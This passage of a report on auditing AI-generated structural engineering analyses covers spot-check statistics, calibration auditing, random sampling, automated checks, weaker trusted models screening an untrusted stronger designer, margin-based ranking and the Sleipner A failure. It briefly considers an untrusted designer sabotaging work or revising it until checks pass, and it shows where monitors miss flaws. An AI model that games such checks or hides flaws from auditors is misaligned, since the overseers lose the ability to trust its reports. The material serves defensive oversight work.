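The 95% figure does not mean that there is a 95% chance of fewer than 28 flaws. That chance also depends on how likely flaws were before the audit. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, combine the two in a model of what they call bounded verification, where a reviewer can check only part of an AI-generated document. The document is either free of errors or contains a known number of them. Their formula for the probability that it is free of errors, given that the checked part was clean, is:

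probability after a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the probability before the check that the document is free of errors, and q is the chance that a document with errors passes. In one of the paper's examples, p is 50%, a bad document contains two false claims, and the reviewer checks five claims. If the document has ten claims, a pass raises the probability that it is free of errors to 82%. If it has 80 claims, a pass raises it only to 53%. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check seven claims in the short document or 53 in the long one.

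The same formula applies to the 400 analyses. The table shows the probability that the whole delivery is sound after 40 clean spot checks.

| Flawed analyses, if there are any | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 91% |
| 5 | 63% | 94% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% |

If the delivery could contain only one flaw, 800 hours of expert checking that finds nothing raises the probability that the delivery is sound by at most three percentage points. If the designer had delivered 800 analyses with the same five possible flaws, the probability that the delivery is sound after a pass would be 56% instead of 63%. With more sound analyses in the delivery, the same number of checks is more likely to miss the flaws, so a pass is weaker evidence.

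Bańka and Chudziak also work out when passing the checks justifies accepting a delivery. If accepting a bad delivery would do 99 times as much harm as accepting a good one would do good, the users need to be at least 99% sure that the delivery is good. If they start out 50% sure and are worried about a single flaw, they would need to check 396 of the 400 analyses and find nothing wrong. If they start out 90% sure, they would still need to check 364.

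The model assumes that selection is random, checks are perfect and all errors are equally important. Bańka and Chudziak tested it by simulating audits of documents assembled from claims that benchmarks had already labelled true or false. The results matched the formula closely, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulated audits followed the model's own assumptions. Choosing p is harder in practice. An untrusted designer's track record is a poor basis for it, so two careful engineers could start from 50% and 90% and reach different decisions from the same clean sample.

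### The verification tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better AI models are harder to audit. The result is about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence, its answers are right 90% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

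Wang asks how accurately an auditor can estimate that average gap from m answers already marked right or wrong. Call the model's error rate ε, and let L be a limit on how quickly the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. If the auditor takes the answers as they come, the smallest achievable worst-case error in the estimate is proportional to:

(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

Wang proves that no method can beat this rate, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test gets a smaller error, proportional to the square root of ε/m and independent of L.

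According to the formula, the uncertainty in the estimate shrinks as errors become rarer, but it grows relative to the error rate. With 40 marked answers, L equal to 1 and constant factors left out, the uncertainty is about 0.11 at an error rate of 5%, or twice the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, it is about 0.06, or six times the error rate.

Calibration is also harder to measure than accuracy. For a model that gets 16% of the answers wrong on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, Wang puts the smallest reliably measurable difference at 0.028 for calibration (the formula itself gives 0.025) and 0.006 for accuracy.

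Wang shows that an auditor with fewer than about 1/ε marked answers, where ε is the error rate, can't detect a calibration error as large as ε. Similarly, auditors who want to see a flaw that affects one analysis in 400 must expect to check hundreds. Wang also proves that nobody can establish a model's calibration from its own outputs, or from another model's opinion of them, without knowing which answers are correct. If the designer attaches a confidence to each analysis, auditors therefore need to know which analyses are correct to check its calibration, and they can find out through re-derivations.

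The cube-root formula does not apply to engineering audits. Counting flawed analyses is simpler than estimating calibration, and the sampling formula already covers it. Wang's auditor also faces an unlimited stream of new questions, while an engineering delivery is finite, so checking all of it leaves no sampling error. Wang calculates that the amount of auditing needed for a chain of AI steps can double with every step if the auditor judges the chain by its final output, but an engineering auditor can inspect the loads, the model and the results separately.

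### Why random choice is still worth paying for

Auditors who know where flaws are likely should look there, because they are more likely to find one than if they select analyses at random. But targeted checks only cover what somebody already suspects. Random selection gives every analysis a chance of being fully re-derived, including those nobody would think to question.

A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If auditors re-derive the 40 most suspicious analyses and find eight flawed, they have no basis for saying how many of the other 360 are flawed.

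The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and targeted audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year almost line by line, and conducts narrower audits of returns that look suspicious. The random audits reveal new kinds of misreporting, provide the estimate of total unpaid tax, and supply the data for the model that picks suspicious returns. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. Similarly, most spot checks of a good design would find nothing.

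Henderson and colleagues used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and estimate its total. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment collected a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. Their method gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and then corrects the estimate for those unequal chances. This removes the bias and collects about as much money, although the estimate varies more from sample to sample.

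Suppose auditors randomly check 20 of the 100 most critical analyses, or one in five, and 20 of the other 300, or one in fifteen. They find two flawed analyses in the critical group and one in the other. To correct for the different chances of selection, they count each flawed critical analysis as five and the other as 15, which gives an estimate of 25 flawed analyses in the whole delivery. Without this correction, scaling up three flawed analyses in 40 checks to all 400 analyses would give 30.

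An unbiased estimate from a small sample can still be far off. If auditors draw 40 analyses with equal chances and find two flawed, the best estimate of the flawed share is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%.

Random checks can also test other safeguards. Singapore's Building Control Act, as reproduced by LawPlayer, lets the Commissioner of Building Control check structural plans and design calculations at random before approving them, even when an accredited checker has already certified them. An auditor can likewise re-derive a random selection of the analyses that passed screening, and any flaws found will be ones the screening missed.

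## What can cheap checks and a weaker trusted model catch?

Forty spot checks leave 360 of the 400 analyses without a re-derivation. Screening covers all 400 and takes half an expert hour per analysis in the running example. Ordinary programs can do part of the screening, and a trusted model can do some of the reading an expert would otherwise do.

### Checks that need no AI

A simple program can check that every load case on the list has an analysis, then compare the loads, material strengths and safety factors in the designer's input files with the required values. It would find the mistake in the pump bracket's start-up case, where the analyst used half the true load. The comparison only works if someone has written the requirements in a form that a program can read.

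The auditor can also check the forces at the supports, which must balance the applied loads in a structure at rest. In normal running, the wall has to push up on the bracket with 6,000 newtons and resist a turning effect of 3,000,000 newton-millimetres. The support forces will balance the loads in the designer's file even if those loads are wrong, so the auditor has to compare them with the loads in the requirements to see whether the model used the right load.

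Unit errors are often large. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a program that reads pounds as newtons applies less than a quarter of the true load. A check for implausible values has a good chance of catching that. The same check would miss the correction factor error in the GKN trial, because a load that is 4% too small looks normal. The auditor has to compare the load with the written instruction to catch it.

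Rerunning an analysis on a finer mesh shows how much the mesh affects the result. Suppose the computed stress in the bracket is 80 MPa on a coarse mesh and 85 MPa with elements half the size. If each refinement halves the error, as it roughly did in the tests on 47 objects, the remaining error is about as large as the 5 MPa change, so the true stress is near 90 MPa. Halving the element size in three dimensions produces eight times as many elements, so this check can use a lot of computing, but it takes little expert time.

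Hand formulas give a rough idea of what the answer should be. The end of a bar fixed at one end sags by:

sag = F × L³ ÷ (3 × E × I)

Here F is the load, L the length, E the material's stiffness and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. For the bracket in ordinary steel, the formula gives 0.75 millimetres. If the designer's analysis gives 7.5 millimetres, a dimension, a unit or the material is wrong.

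Engineers also have standard tests for the finite element program itself. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including symmetry checks and the patch test, in which a few irregularly shaped elements have to reproduce uniform stress exactly.

### Why checking a solution is cheaper than finding it

In a linear problem, doubling the loads doubles the displacements. To solve one, a finite element program has to find the displacements u in the equation:

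K u = f

The list f contains the forces at the points of the mesh. The stiffness matrix K is a table of numbers that converts any set of displacements into the forces needed to produce them. For a single spring, the equation reduces to stiffness times extension equals force.

Take two springs in a row, the first attached to a wall. The first has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre and the second a stiffness of 1, and a force of 2 newtons pulls on the free end. The equations for the two displacements are:

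3u₁ − u₂ = 0

−u₁ + u₂ = 2

Finding u₁ and u₂ takes some algebra, but checking a proposed answer of 1 and 3 millimetres only takes substitution: 3 − 3 is 0, and −1 + 3 is 2.

The gap between the work of solving for u and the work of checking it grows quickly with the size of the problem. With n unknowns, ordinary elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications, while multiplying K by u to check the answer takes n². For 10,000 unknowns, elimination takes about 3,300 times as many multiplications as the check. Real stiffness matrices consist mostly of zeros, which speeds up both jobs and narrows the gap, but the check still needs only one pass through the nonzero entries.

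Rounding means that K u never equals f exactly. The condition number of K measures how strongly the matrix can amplify this mismatch. The relative error in the displacements is at most the condition number times the relative mismatch in the forces. If the condition number is a million and the mismatch is one part in a billion, the displacements are accurate to within one part in a thousand.

The auditors' own program should build the stiffness matrix K from the mesh, the materials and the supports. If it takes K from the designer, the check covers only the final step of the calculation.

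Buckling is harder to check by substitution. Substitution can confirm that a structure could buckle at the load the designer reports, but a structure has many such loads and fails at the lowest one. A designer that reported the second-lowest load would therefore pass the check. Showing that no lower load exists takes more work than substitution.

### A correct solution for the wrong beam

Suppose a steel beam spans 6 metres between two columns and carries 20 newtons per millimetre along its length. The designer assumes that the columns keep the beam's ends from turning. The largest bending moment is then the load per millimetre times the span squared, divided by 12, or 60 million newton-millimetres. That moment produces a stress of 150 MPa in this beam. With a strength of 250 MPa and a safety factor of 1.5, the reported margin is 0.11.

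But the drawings show a light bolted connection that lets the ends turn, so the divisor is 8 instead of 12. The moment is then 90 million newton-millimetres and the stress is 225 MPa, which gives a true margin of −0.26.

All the checks described so far can miss this error. The loads and units match the requirements. Each support carries 60,000 newtons with either type of connection, so the forces balance. The displacements satisfy K u = f, because the wrong support is already part of K. A finer mesh gives a more accurate stress, but still for the wrong support. The hand formula also agrees with the analysis if the auditor picks the one for rigidly held ends.

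Errors like this are common in simulations that AI models set up. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes cases such as a valid material assigned to the wrong region. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the eight best open-weight models produced no solution for an average of 9.9% of mechanical engineering tasks, which anyone would notice. For another 17.1%, the solutions ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect.

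*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three layers of automatic checks for beams, trusses and frames. The first layer tests the solver on ten standard problems. The solver's results must be within 1% of a textbook formula or, where no simple formula exists, within 2 to 3% of a separate commercial program. The second confirms that a structural model has mesh points, loads and at least one fixed direction of movement. The third compares the computed stresses and deflections with the limits in the building code.

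The beam with the wrong support would pass the automatic part of the second layer, because the correct and incorrect versions both have fixed directions of movement. The system also shows the user a picture of the structure with its supports and loads and waits for confirmation. A user who knew the real connection might notice the mistake in the picture. In the tests, a script gave the confirmation, so the results don't measure how often people would notice such mistakes.

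Those tests covered 44 design cases, with ten runs of each. Without feedback from the checks, 56.8% of the AI agents' designs met the code, compared with 98.6% when the agents received a list of violations and could revise the design. About six of the 440 runs still failed, all on frames. The system marked these as failures and left the decision to the engineer. The feedback took two to three times as much computing, but each design still cost only about 0.05 yuan.

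Automatic checks are very good at finding designs that break a known limit, as long as the model of the structure is right. Luo, Lin and colleagues measured the 98.6% compliance with the same checker that had guided the revisions, and they planted no modelling errors, so the figure is not a rate of error detection. An auditor should also ask which checks the designer has already used, because if the designer revised its work until a check passed, running that check again gives almost no new information.

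### What a trusted model adds

To find the wrong support, someone has to compare the simulation model with the drawing of the connection. A trusted model can attempt such comparisons across all 400 analyses. It can read each report and check whether the conclusion follows from the results, whether two documents give different loads for the same part, and whether anyone has justified an unusual modelling choice. It can also rank the analyses so that experts start with the most suspicious. It will make mistakes, and supports were also a weak point of the AI system that set up simulations from structural drawings.

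A weaker trusted model's value as a screen depends on its false alarm rate and its hit rate. The hit rate is the share of flawed analyses that it flags, and estimates the identification probability. Suppose 10 of the 400 analyses are flawed, the hit rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 10%. The model flags 7 flawed analyses and 39 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The 354 unflagged analyses still include 3 flawed ones.

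The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a model that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. In the running example, screening replaces ten re-derivations. If one analysis is flawed, those ten would include it only 2.5% of the time, so even a low hit rate can improve on them. But false alarms can use up the re-derivations that are left.

To measure the hit rate, auditors need analyses with known flaws, and the easiest way to get them is to plant errors in sound work. The most thorough recent example is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which planted 357 errors in copies of 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong equations, inconsistent numbers and misquoted sources. Twelve AI reviewing systems then read these copies and copies with no planted errors.

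The choice of model mattered most. When given a one-sentence prompt to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3% but barely helped GPT-5.5. Two small open models that their developers had trained to write reviews found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, their own field. These are not the newest models, but their results vary too much to assume that any trusted model will be good enough.

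Tools helped when they gave the model an ability it lacked. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91.1% when it could also run code. For mathematical errors, the figure rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. This suggests giving a trusted model the programs described above instead of having it check the numbers by reading alone.

Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the false positives came mainly from objections to the mathematics. A real paper with no planted errors may still contain mistakes, so Zubeldia and colleagues had to check whether each objection was right. The same problem arises in engineering, where showing that a flag was a false alarm may require redoing the derivation.

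Planted errors can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that models found the first set of errors planted in ten psychology papers so easily that the set was useless, and the next set had to be subtler. Planted errors can also fit badly with the text around them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into 257 AI papers. Human raters looked at 50 of them and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might notice the awkward passage without understanding what is wrong with the claim.

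Natural flaws avoid these problems, but auditors only know about the ones someone has found. The best commercial model in the mechanical engineering tests found real mistakes that people had made in the tasks and reference solutions, about as many as it made itself when building the simpler models. Nobody knows how many it missed, so this result doesn't give a hit rate. A collection of errors from past projects will likewise contain too few of the errors that are hardest to find. Auditors should therefore test the model on both natural and planted flaws, and be wary if it does much better on the planted ones. Spot checks can add to the collection of natural flaws.

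Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model catches 28 of 40 planted flaws, its hit rate on flaws of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 83%. The rate for deliberate flaws may also differ. In tests on deliberately flawed machine-learning research code, AI auditors located the flaw about half the time.

### Can AI models write tests that expose wrong code?

The best evidence from engineering simulation concerns a slightly different skill, writing tests for programs. In FEM-Bench, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues gave ten AI models 33 tasks from an introductory graduate course. For each task, a model had to write part of a finite element or structural analysis program and, separately, tests for such a program. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every wrong one the researchers had prepared for it. The score therefore combines the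 hit rate and the false alarm rate.

One of the simplest tasks concerns the stiffness matrix of a beam in three dimensions. The wrong version swaps the beam's resistance to bending up and down with its resistance to bending sideways. The matrix is still symmetric, as it should be, so it passes a symmetry test, but it fails a test that loads the end of the beam and compares the movement with the hand formula.

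GPT-5 wrote the best tests, with an average success rate of 73.8%. For complete buckling analyses, all ten models scored zero at writing tests that reliably told a correct analysis from an incorrect one, even though nine of them could write the analysis correctly when given all the supporting functions.

A successor with 17 harder tasks appeared in November. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models, giving each five attempts per task and no chance to run the code. The table shows six of the models.

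| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at programming but mediocre at testing. GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs roughly a fortieth as much per word, wrote far fewer correct programs but much better tests. The two columns measure different things, so a model with a higher figure in the second column is not necessarily better at testing than at programming. But the rankings clearly differ, which gives some hope that a weaker model can check a stronger one.

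On single tasks, a model's success at solving the task did not always match its success at writing tests for it. One task asks for the formulas that describe how a particular triangular plate element deforms. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 never got these formulas right in five attempts, yet all their tests for the formulas succeeded. The next task uses the same element to calculate how a thin plate bends. Given the supporting functions, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program every time, but none of its tests for that program succeeded.

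These tests differ from an audit in two important ways. The models received a description of each test they had to write, so they did not have to decide what to check. The researchers also prepared the wrong programs themselves, whereas an audit would look for mistakes that a strong AI model had made and overlooked.

Hamdi and colleagues also studied mistakes of that kind. They let six models run and revise their code, then examined 249 runs in which a model tested its program and submitted it, but the program was wrong. In 73.1% of these runs, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. In 70.3%, the model treated general properties such as symmetry as proof that the numbers were right. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program. A few tests were too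 lenient to fail anything, including one by GPT-5.6 Luna that would have accepted a structure that did not move at all under load.

These percentages understate the value of general checks, because a run does not appear among the 249 failures if a symmetry test exposed a mistake and the model fixed it. The figures cover only what is left after such checks, but they can still help an auditor decide what to add. The obvious additions are irregular shapes, several kinds of loading and numerical answers from an outside source.

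A separate tester seems to help catch errors. In a further experiment, one model wrote the program while another, which did not see the source code, wrote tests from the task description and decided when to submit. The first version of one program matched a known formula to about eleven decimal places but was still wrong. The tester tried other loads and meshes, then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one did not, which led the programmer to the error.

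When GPT-6 Astra programmed and Claude Fable 5.1 tested, 6 of 85 submitted programs were wrong. When they swapped roles, 10 of 85 were wrong. Across both pairings, about 9% of the programs that a leading model had tested and approved were still wrong. The pairing with fewer wrong programs had the tester with the lower test-writing score. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that a benchmark score is a poor substitute for trying out the actual combination of designer and checker.

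### How to choose the checker

Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Who Should Verify?* that picking the trusted model that does best on its own can be a mistake. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed the answers of another model, which had got 786 of the same 1,000 questions right.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct after review |
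|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 of 214 | 122 of 786 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 of 214 | 66 of 786 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini corrected about the same number of errors, but Haiku 4.5 objected to nearly twice as many correct answers and made the set of answers worse overall. If the same rates applied to 400 sound analyses, Haiku 4.5 would raise about 62 false alarms and GPT-5.4-mini about 34. The two models had identical scores as solvers, so those scores did not predict this difference.

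Bui and Mai then chose reviewers by how accurate the answers were after review. On new questions, this gave 79.7% correct answers, compared with 76.8% when they chose reviewers by solo performance. For two of the four models whose answers were reviewed, the method recommended using no reviewer. Choosing by reviewed answers made no difference in a second experiment, which used short numerical reports and a small model with three different sets of review instructions. The original reports were right in only 154 of 512 cases and the best reviewer raised that to 175, so the options differed little.

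Comparing reviewers properly requires verified answers, which take a lot of work to produce. Bui and Mai's method reduces that work by skipping questions on which all the options agree, since those can't change the ranking. To find an option within one percentage point of the best on 700 questions, it needed 223 verified answers on average, compared with 599 when it picked questions at random. At 20 hours per re-derivation, 223 answers would still take 4,460 hours, more than five times the audit budget, so engineering auditors would have to compare trusted models mainly on planted flaws and past projects. Because the method skips agreements, it also can't measure how often all the reviewers make the same mistake.

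### Can a weaker model check a stronger designer?

Some evidence from mathematics supports the idea that checking is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to difficult problems and then judged each step of their own work. On all but a few problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is easier than it sounds. If 80 of 100 steps are right, a checker that approves every step judges 80 correctly, and a checker that flags more wrong steps than right ones does better. Since the models checked their own work, the result also does not show how well a weaker model would check a stronger one's.

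*Variation in Verification* (2025) did test such combinations, with 15 models checking the answers of 15 others. As the models that wrote the answers became more capable, the checkers accepted nearly all the correct answers but had more trouble rejecting the wrong ones. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The beam with the wrong support is an error of this second kind, because the calculation is correct but starts from a bad assumption.

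These findings are compatible. A weaker model doesn't need to understand everything the designer did if it can compare the work with an independent reference, such as a requirement, a drawing or a formula. It could find the wrong support by noticing that the drawing shows a connection that can turn. It is much less able to judge whether an unfamiliar material model suits a new alloy, or whether the designer has overlooked a way for the structure to fail. On those questions, a clean report may only mean that the weaker model accepted the designer's argument.

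Auditors should therefore measure hit rates separately for each kind of flaw. A trusted model might catch 90% of mismatched loads but only 10% of unsuitable failure criteria, and an average would hide the weakness. Auditors should treat analyses as unscreened for the kinds of flaw the model rarely catches, no matter how many analyses it has passed.

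## Which load cases deserve the closest scrutiny?

The 800-hour budget is enough for 40 re-derivations, so auditors who don't want to choose entirely at random need a way to rank the 400 analyses. Engineers designing a structure have a similar problem, and they start with the load cases that leave the smallest margins.

### How a few load cases size a structure

A part that is strong enough for its worst load case is strong enough for all the others. The governing case at a given location is the load case that leaves the lowest margin there. To find it, a program calculates the margin at every location under every load case and keeps the lowest. If stress is proportional to load, the stresses from different loads add up, so the program can solve the model once for each basic load, such as weight or wind, then scale and add the results to cover hundreds of combinations. A few cases usually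 govern most of the structure.

The governing case doesn't always have the largest loads. A storage tank that is heavy enough to stay put in a storm when full may pull on its anchor bolts when empty, so the bolts need to be strong enough for the empty tank.

### Why small margins come first

Let m be the reported margin, and let e be the fraction by which the true stress exceeds the reported stress, so that e is 0.06 if the true stress is 6% higher. Then:

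true margin = (1 + m) ÷ (1 + e) − 1

The true margin is negative whenever e is greater than m. A 6% error makes a 5% margin negative, but a 100% margin does not go negative until the true stress is more than double the reported stress. In the beam example, the wrong support raised the stress from 150 to 225 MPa, so e was 0.5, and the same mistake would make any reported margin below 50% negative.

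A part that fails the requirement will not necessarily break, because the requirement includes a safety factor. With a safety factor of 1.5 and a reported margin of 5%, the actual stress would have to be about 58% higher than reported to reach the allowable value.

When errors are small, ranking by margin makes re-derivations much more likely to catch a dangerous one. Suppose one of the 400 analyses has an error e of 0.1, and 60 of them report margins below 0.1. The error is dangerous only if it is in one of those 60. If it is, re-deriving the 40 analyses with the smallest margins has a 67% chance of including it, compared with 10% for 40 random spot checks.

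### When the error hides in the margin

This advantage shrinks as errors get larger. If e is 1 and 380 of the analyses report margins below 1, a dangerous error could be in any of the 380. If it is equally likely to be in any of them, the 40 analyses with the smallest margins include it about 10.5% of the time, hardly better than a random draw.

In practice the ranking may do worse than that, because the error changes the reported margin too. Rearranging the formula gives:

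1 + reported margin = (1 + true margin) × (1 + e)

The more an analysis understates the stress, the more it overstates the margin and the further it moves down the list. The pump bracket in the table shows this effect, under the assumptions that an earthquake raises the force on it to 8,400 newtons and that a technician's weight adds 1,000 newtons to the normal load.

| Load case | Force used (newtons) | True force (newtons) | Reported margin | True margin |
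|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 8,400 | 8,400 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Technician standing on it | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Normal running | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Start-up | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.85 | −0.07 |

Start-up is the governing load case, but in the designer's figures it is tied for least critical. An auditor who re-derived only the two cases with the smallest reported margins would find both correct and miss the failure at start-up.

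Even without sabotage, an analysis can make the safety margin look larger than it is. Honest errors can go in either direction, but the dangerous ones understate the stress or overstate the strength.

Reported margins are also less useful for choosing what to check when a design is highly optimised. If the designer has trimmed every part until it only just passes, hundreds of analyses will have margins close to zero, and a difference of a percentage point or two is a poor reason to check one rather than another.

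### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger, deep enough for the deck to float over it. A wall cracked, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Everyone on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about US$700 million. Police found no evidence of criminal negligence, according to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which draws partly on the companies' internal reports.

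The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. Where cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater, which pressed on walls that had no water on the other side to balance the pressure.

Such a wall behaves much like a beam. The water pushes evenly along its length, and each end carries half the load. Shear, the force that tends to slice the wall away from its support, is greatest at the ends. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a reworking of the problem by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, uses a simplified wall 5 metres long. For each metre of the wall's height, the shear at each end is the water pressure times 2.5 metres, or about 1.7 million newtons under 70 metres of water.

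The designers took the shear from a finite element model of the whole structure instead. According to Wackers, the team had made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They shortened the walls by filling the sharp corners with concrete, which put a triangular element in each corner of the tricell model and left four elements along the wall instead of six. Some elements were also skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees, though the team's handbook for the software reported good results up to 45. Gudmestad (2019), in *Management of Challenges During the Construction of Offshore Facilities*, blames the triangular elements and points out that the software's manual warned against using them where stresses are high.

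NAFEMS tried a coarse mesh with similar distortions. The shear was about 48% off at the centre of the element, and about 62% off if an engineer used the centre value as the shear at the end of the wall. The forces at the nodes balanced the water pressure exactly however coarse the mesh was, so checking that the support forces balance the loads would not have caught the error. Refining the mesh would have been a better test, because the stresses would have kept changing.

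Accounts of the size of the error differ slightly. OGJ's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), a trade magazine's report on the investigation by Statoil, the state oil company that owned the platform, gives the calculated shear as 53% of the correct value. That is an underestimate of 47%, which Gudmestad also gives, while Wackers gives about 43% and NAFEMS about 45%.

The 47% is a percentage of the true shear, not the reported shear. If the calculation gave 53% of the true shear, the true shear was 1.89 times the reported value, so e was 0.89. Even the lowest of the three figures makes e about 0.75, which would eliminate a reported margin of 70%.

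The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. The engineering firm responsible for the design hired two members of Collins and colleagues' team to help explain the failure. The two analysed the tricell with a more realistic model of reinforced concrete. The table gives their reported pressures, expressed as depths of water.

| Depth of water (metres) | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 62 | Failure predicted by the later analysis |
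| 65 | Estimated pressure when the wall failed |
| 70 | Pressure the wall had to resist |
| 105 | The same with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 | Failure predicted by the design code's rules for shear |

The code's rules overestimated how much lengthwise compression helped the concrete wall resist shear. By those rules the margin was 120 ÷ 105 − 1, or 0.14, but the actual margin was −0.38. The 120-metre figure appears to be based on the correct shear. If so, the designers' own figures, with little more than half that shear, would have implied a margin of more than 1. This fits OGJ's account, in which Statoil's investigators concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

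The company's software checked several thousand locations for several hundred load cases, roughly a million combinations, and selected the ones that appeared critical for engineers to check by hand. It never selected the ends of the tricell walls, because the calculated shear there was too low and the calculated strength too high.

An earlier platform, Statfjord A, had leaked at its tricells, and Gudmestad reports that the concept study for Sleipner therefore called for very thorough reviews there. The firm hired to verify the design proposed a separate analysis of the critical regions, but Statoil, which was trying to save money, did not approve it. Nobody made the usual check with a simple beam formula. Wackers adds that the verifiers saw only the documents that Statoil selected for them.

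Wackers objects to calling any of this an error, because every choice looked reasonable to experienced engineers at the time. Consultants had reviewed the skewed elements, and the team had decided that those in the tricells didn't matter. A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. Both views can be right, because the calculation is easy but somebody first has to pick that wall out of thousands of locations. The software's list gave no reason to pick it, though the history of Statfjord A did.

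The engineers went back to the hand methods of 20 years earlier to design the replacement. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and built most of the structure.

### Ranking by the auditors' own estimates

Auditors can estimate the margins themselves from the requirements and drawings, using textbook formulas, instead of relying on the designer's margins. The estimates can be rough. For the simplified Sleipner wall, NAFEMS got the shear exactly right by hand, the bending about 14% too high, and the force along the wall about 9% too low. An estimate accurate to within 20% can't reveal a missed 4% correction, but it would easily reveal shear at nearly twice the reported value.

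Auditors can catch large errors by comparing their rough estimates with the designer's reported margins, and small errors matter only where the margin is small. They can therefore rank each analysis by the lower of the designer's margin and their own, and investigate any difference too large for the roughness of the estimate to explain. For the pump bracket, this puts start-up first.

At half an hour each, 400 estimates would take 200 hours, as much as the whole screening step in the running example. A trusted model could do some of them, and one estimate for a part often covers several load cases. Japan's inspectors used an even quicker check, looking through drawings for slender members and light reinforcement.

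Collins and colleagues say that simple hand calculations can supply most of the important design quantities for any structure, however complex. That may be too optimistic for problems such as a crash or a vibrating structure in moving water. If no simple formula exists, the auditors should treat the margin as unknown instead of using the designer's figure.

### Consequences and assumptions

An error matters more if the failure of one part would bring down the rest. At Sleipner, a wall that kept the sea out of a shaft was an obvious candidate for scrutiny. Wackers points out that on the preceding platforms the tops of the tricells were closed, and the crew could control the water inside with pipes and pumps. Sleipner's tricells had a hole 50 centimetres wide instead, so nobody could shut off the water once a wall had cracked. An auditor who compared the drawings could have seen, without calculating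 any stress, that a crack had become more dangerous.

Ranking load cases by the consequences of failure is fairly safe because those consequences depend on what the part does, not on what the designer's analysis reports. But this may not narrow the choice enough, since the failure of almost any main part could be catastrophic in a structure with little redundancy.

Auditors can also look for analyses whose result depends heavily on an assumption. They vary each doubtful assumption within a plausible range and check whether the margin falls below zero. The beam's margin drops from 0.11 to −0.26 if its ends can rotate, so its end connections deserve a close look even if nobody has found a mistake.

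Buckling is even more sensitive. In the textbook formula, a slender column carries four times as much load if its ends can't turn as it does if they can. If the analyst wrongly assumes the ends can't turn, a reported margin of 2, normally very comfortable, is really 3 ÷ 4 − 1, or −0.25. Ranking by reported margin would put such a column near the bottom of the list.

### Load cases that nobody listed

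Auditors should write their own list of load cases before ranking them, because a ranking can't include a case that is missing from the list. The list should draw on the design codes and cover every stage of the structure's life, from construction and transport to repair and removal. The Sleipner platform's worst water pressure came during construction, when the base was about 20 metres deeper than it would be in service. The designers had allowed for that depth, but a list limited to normal operation would have left it out.

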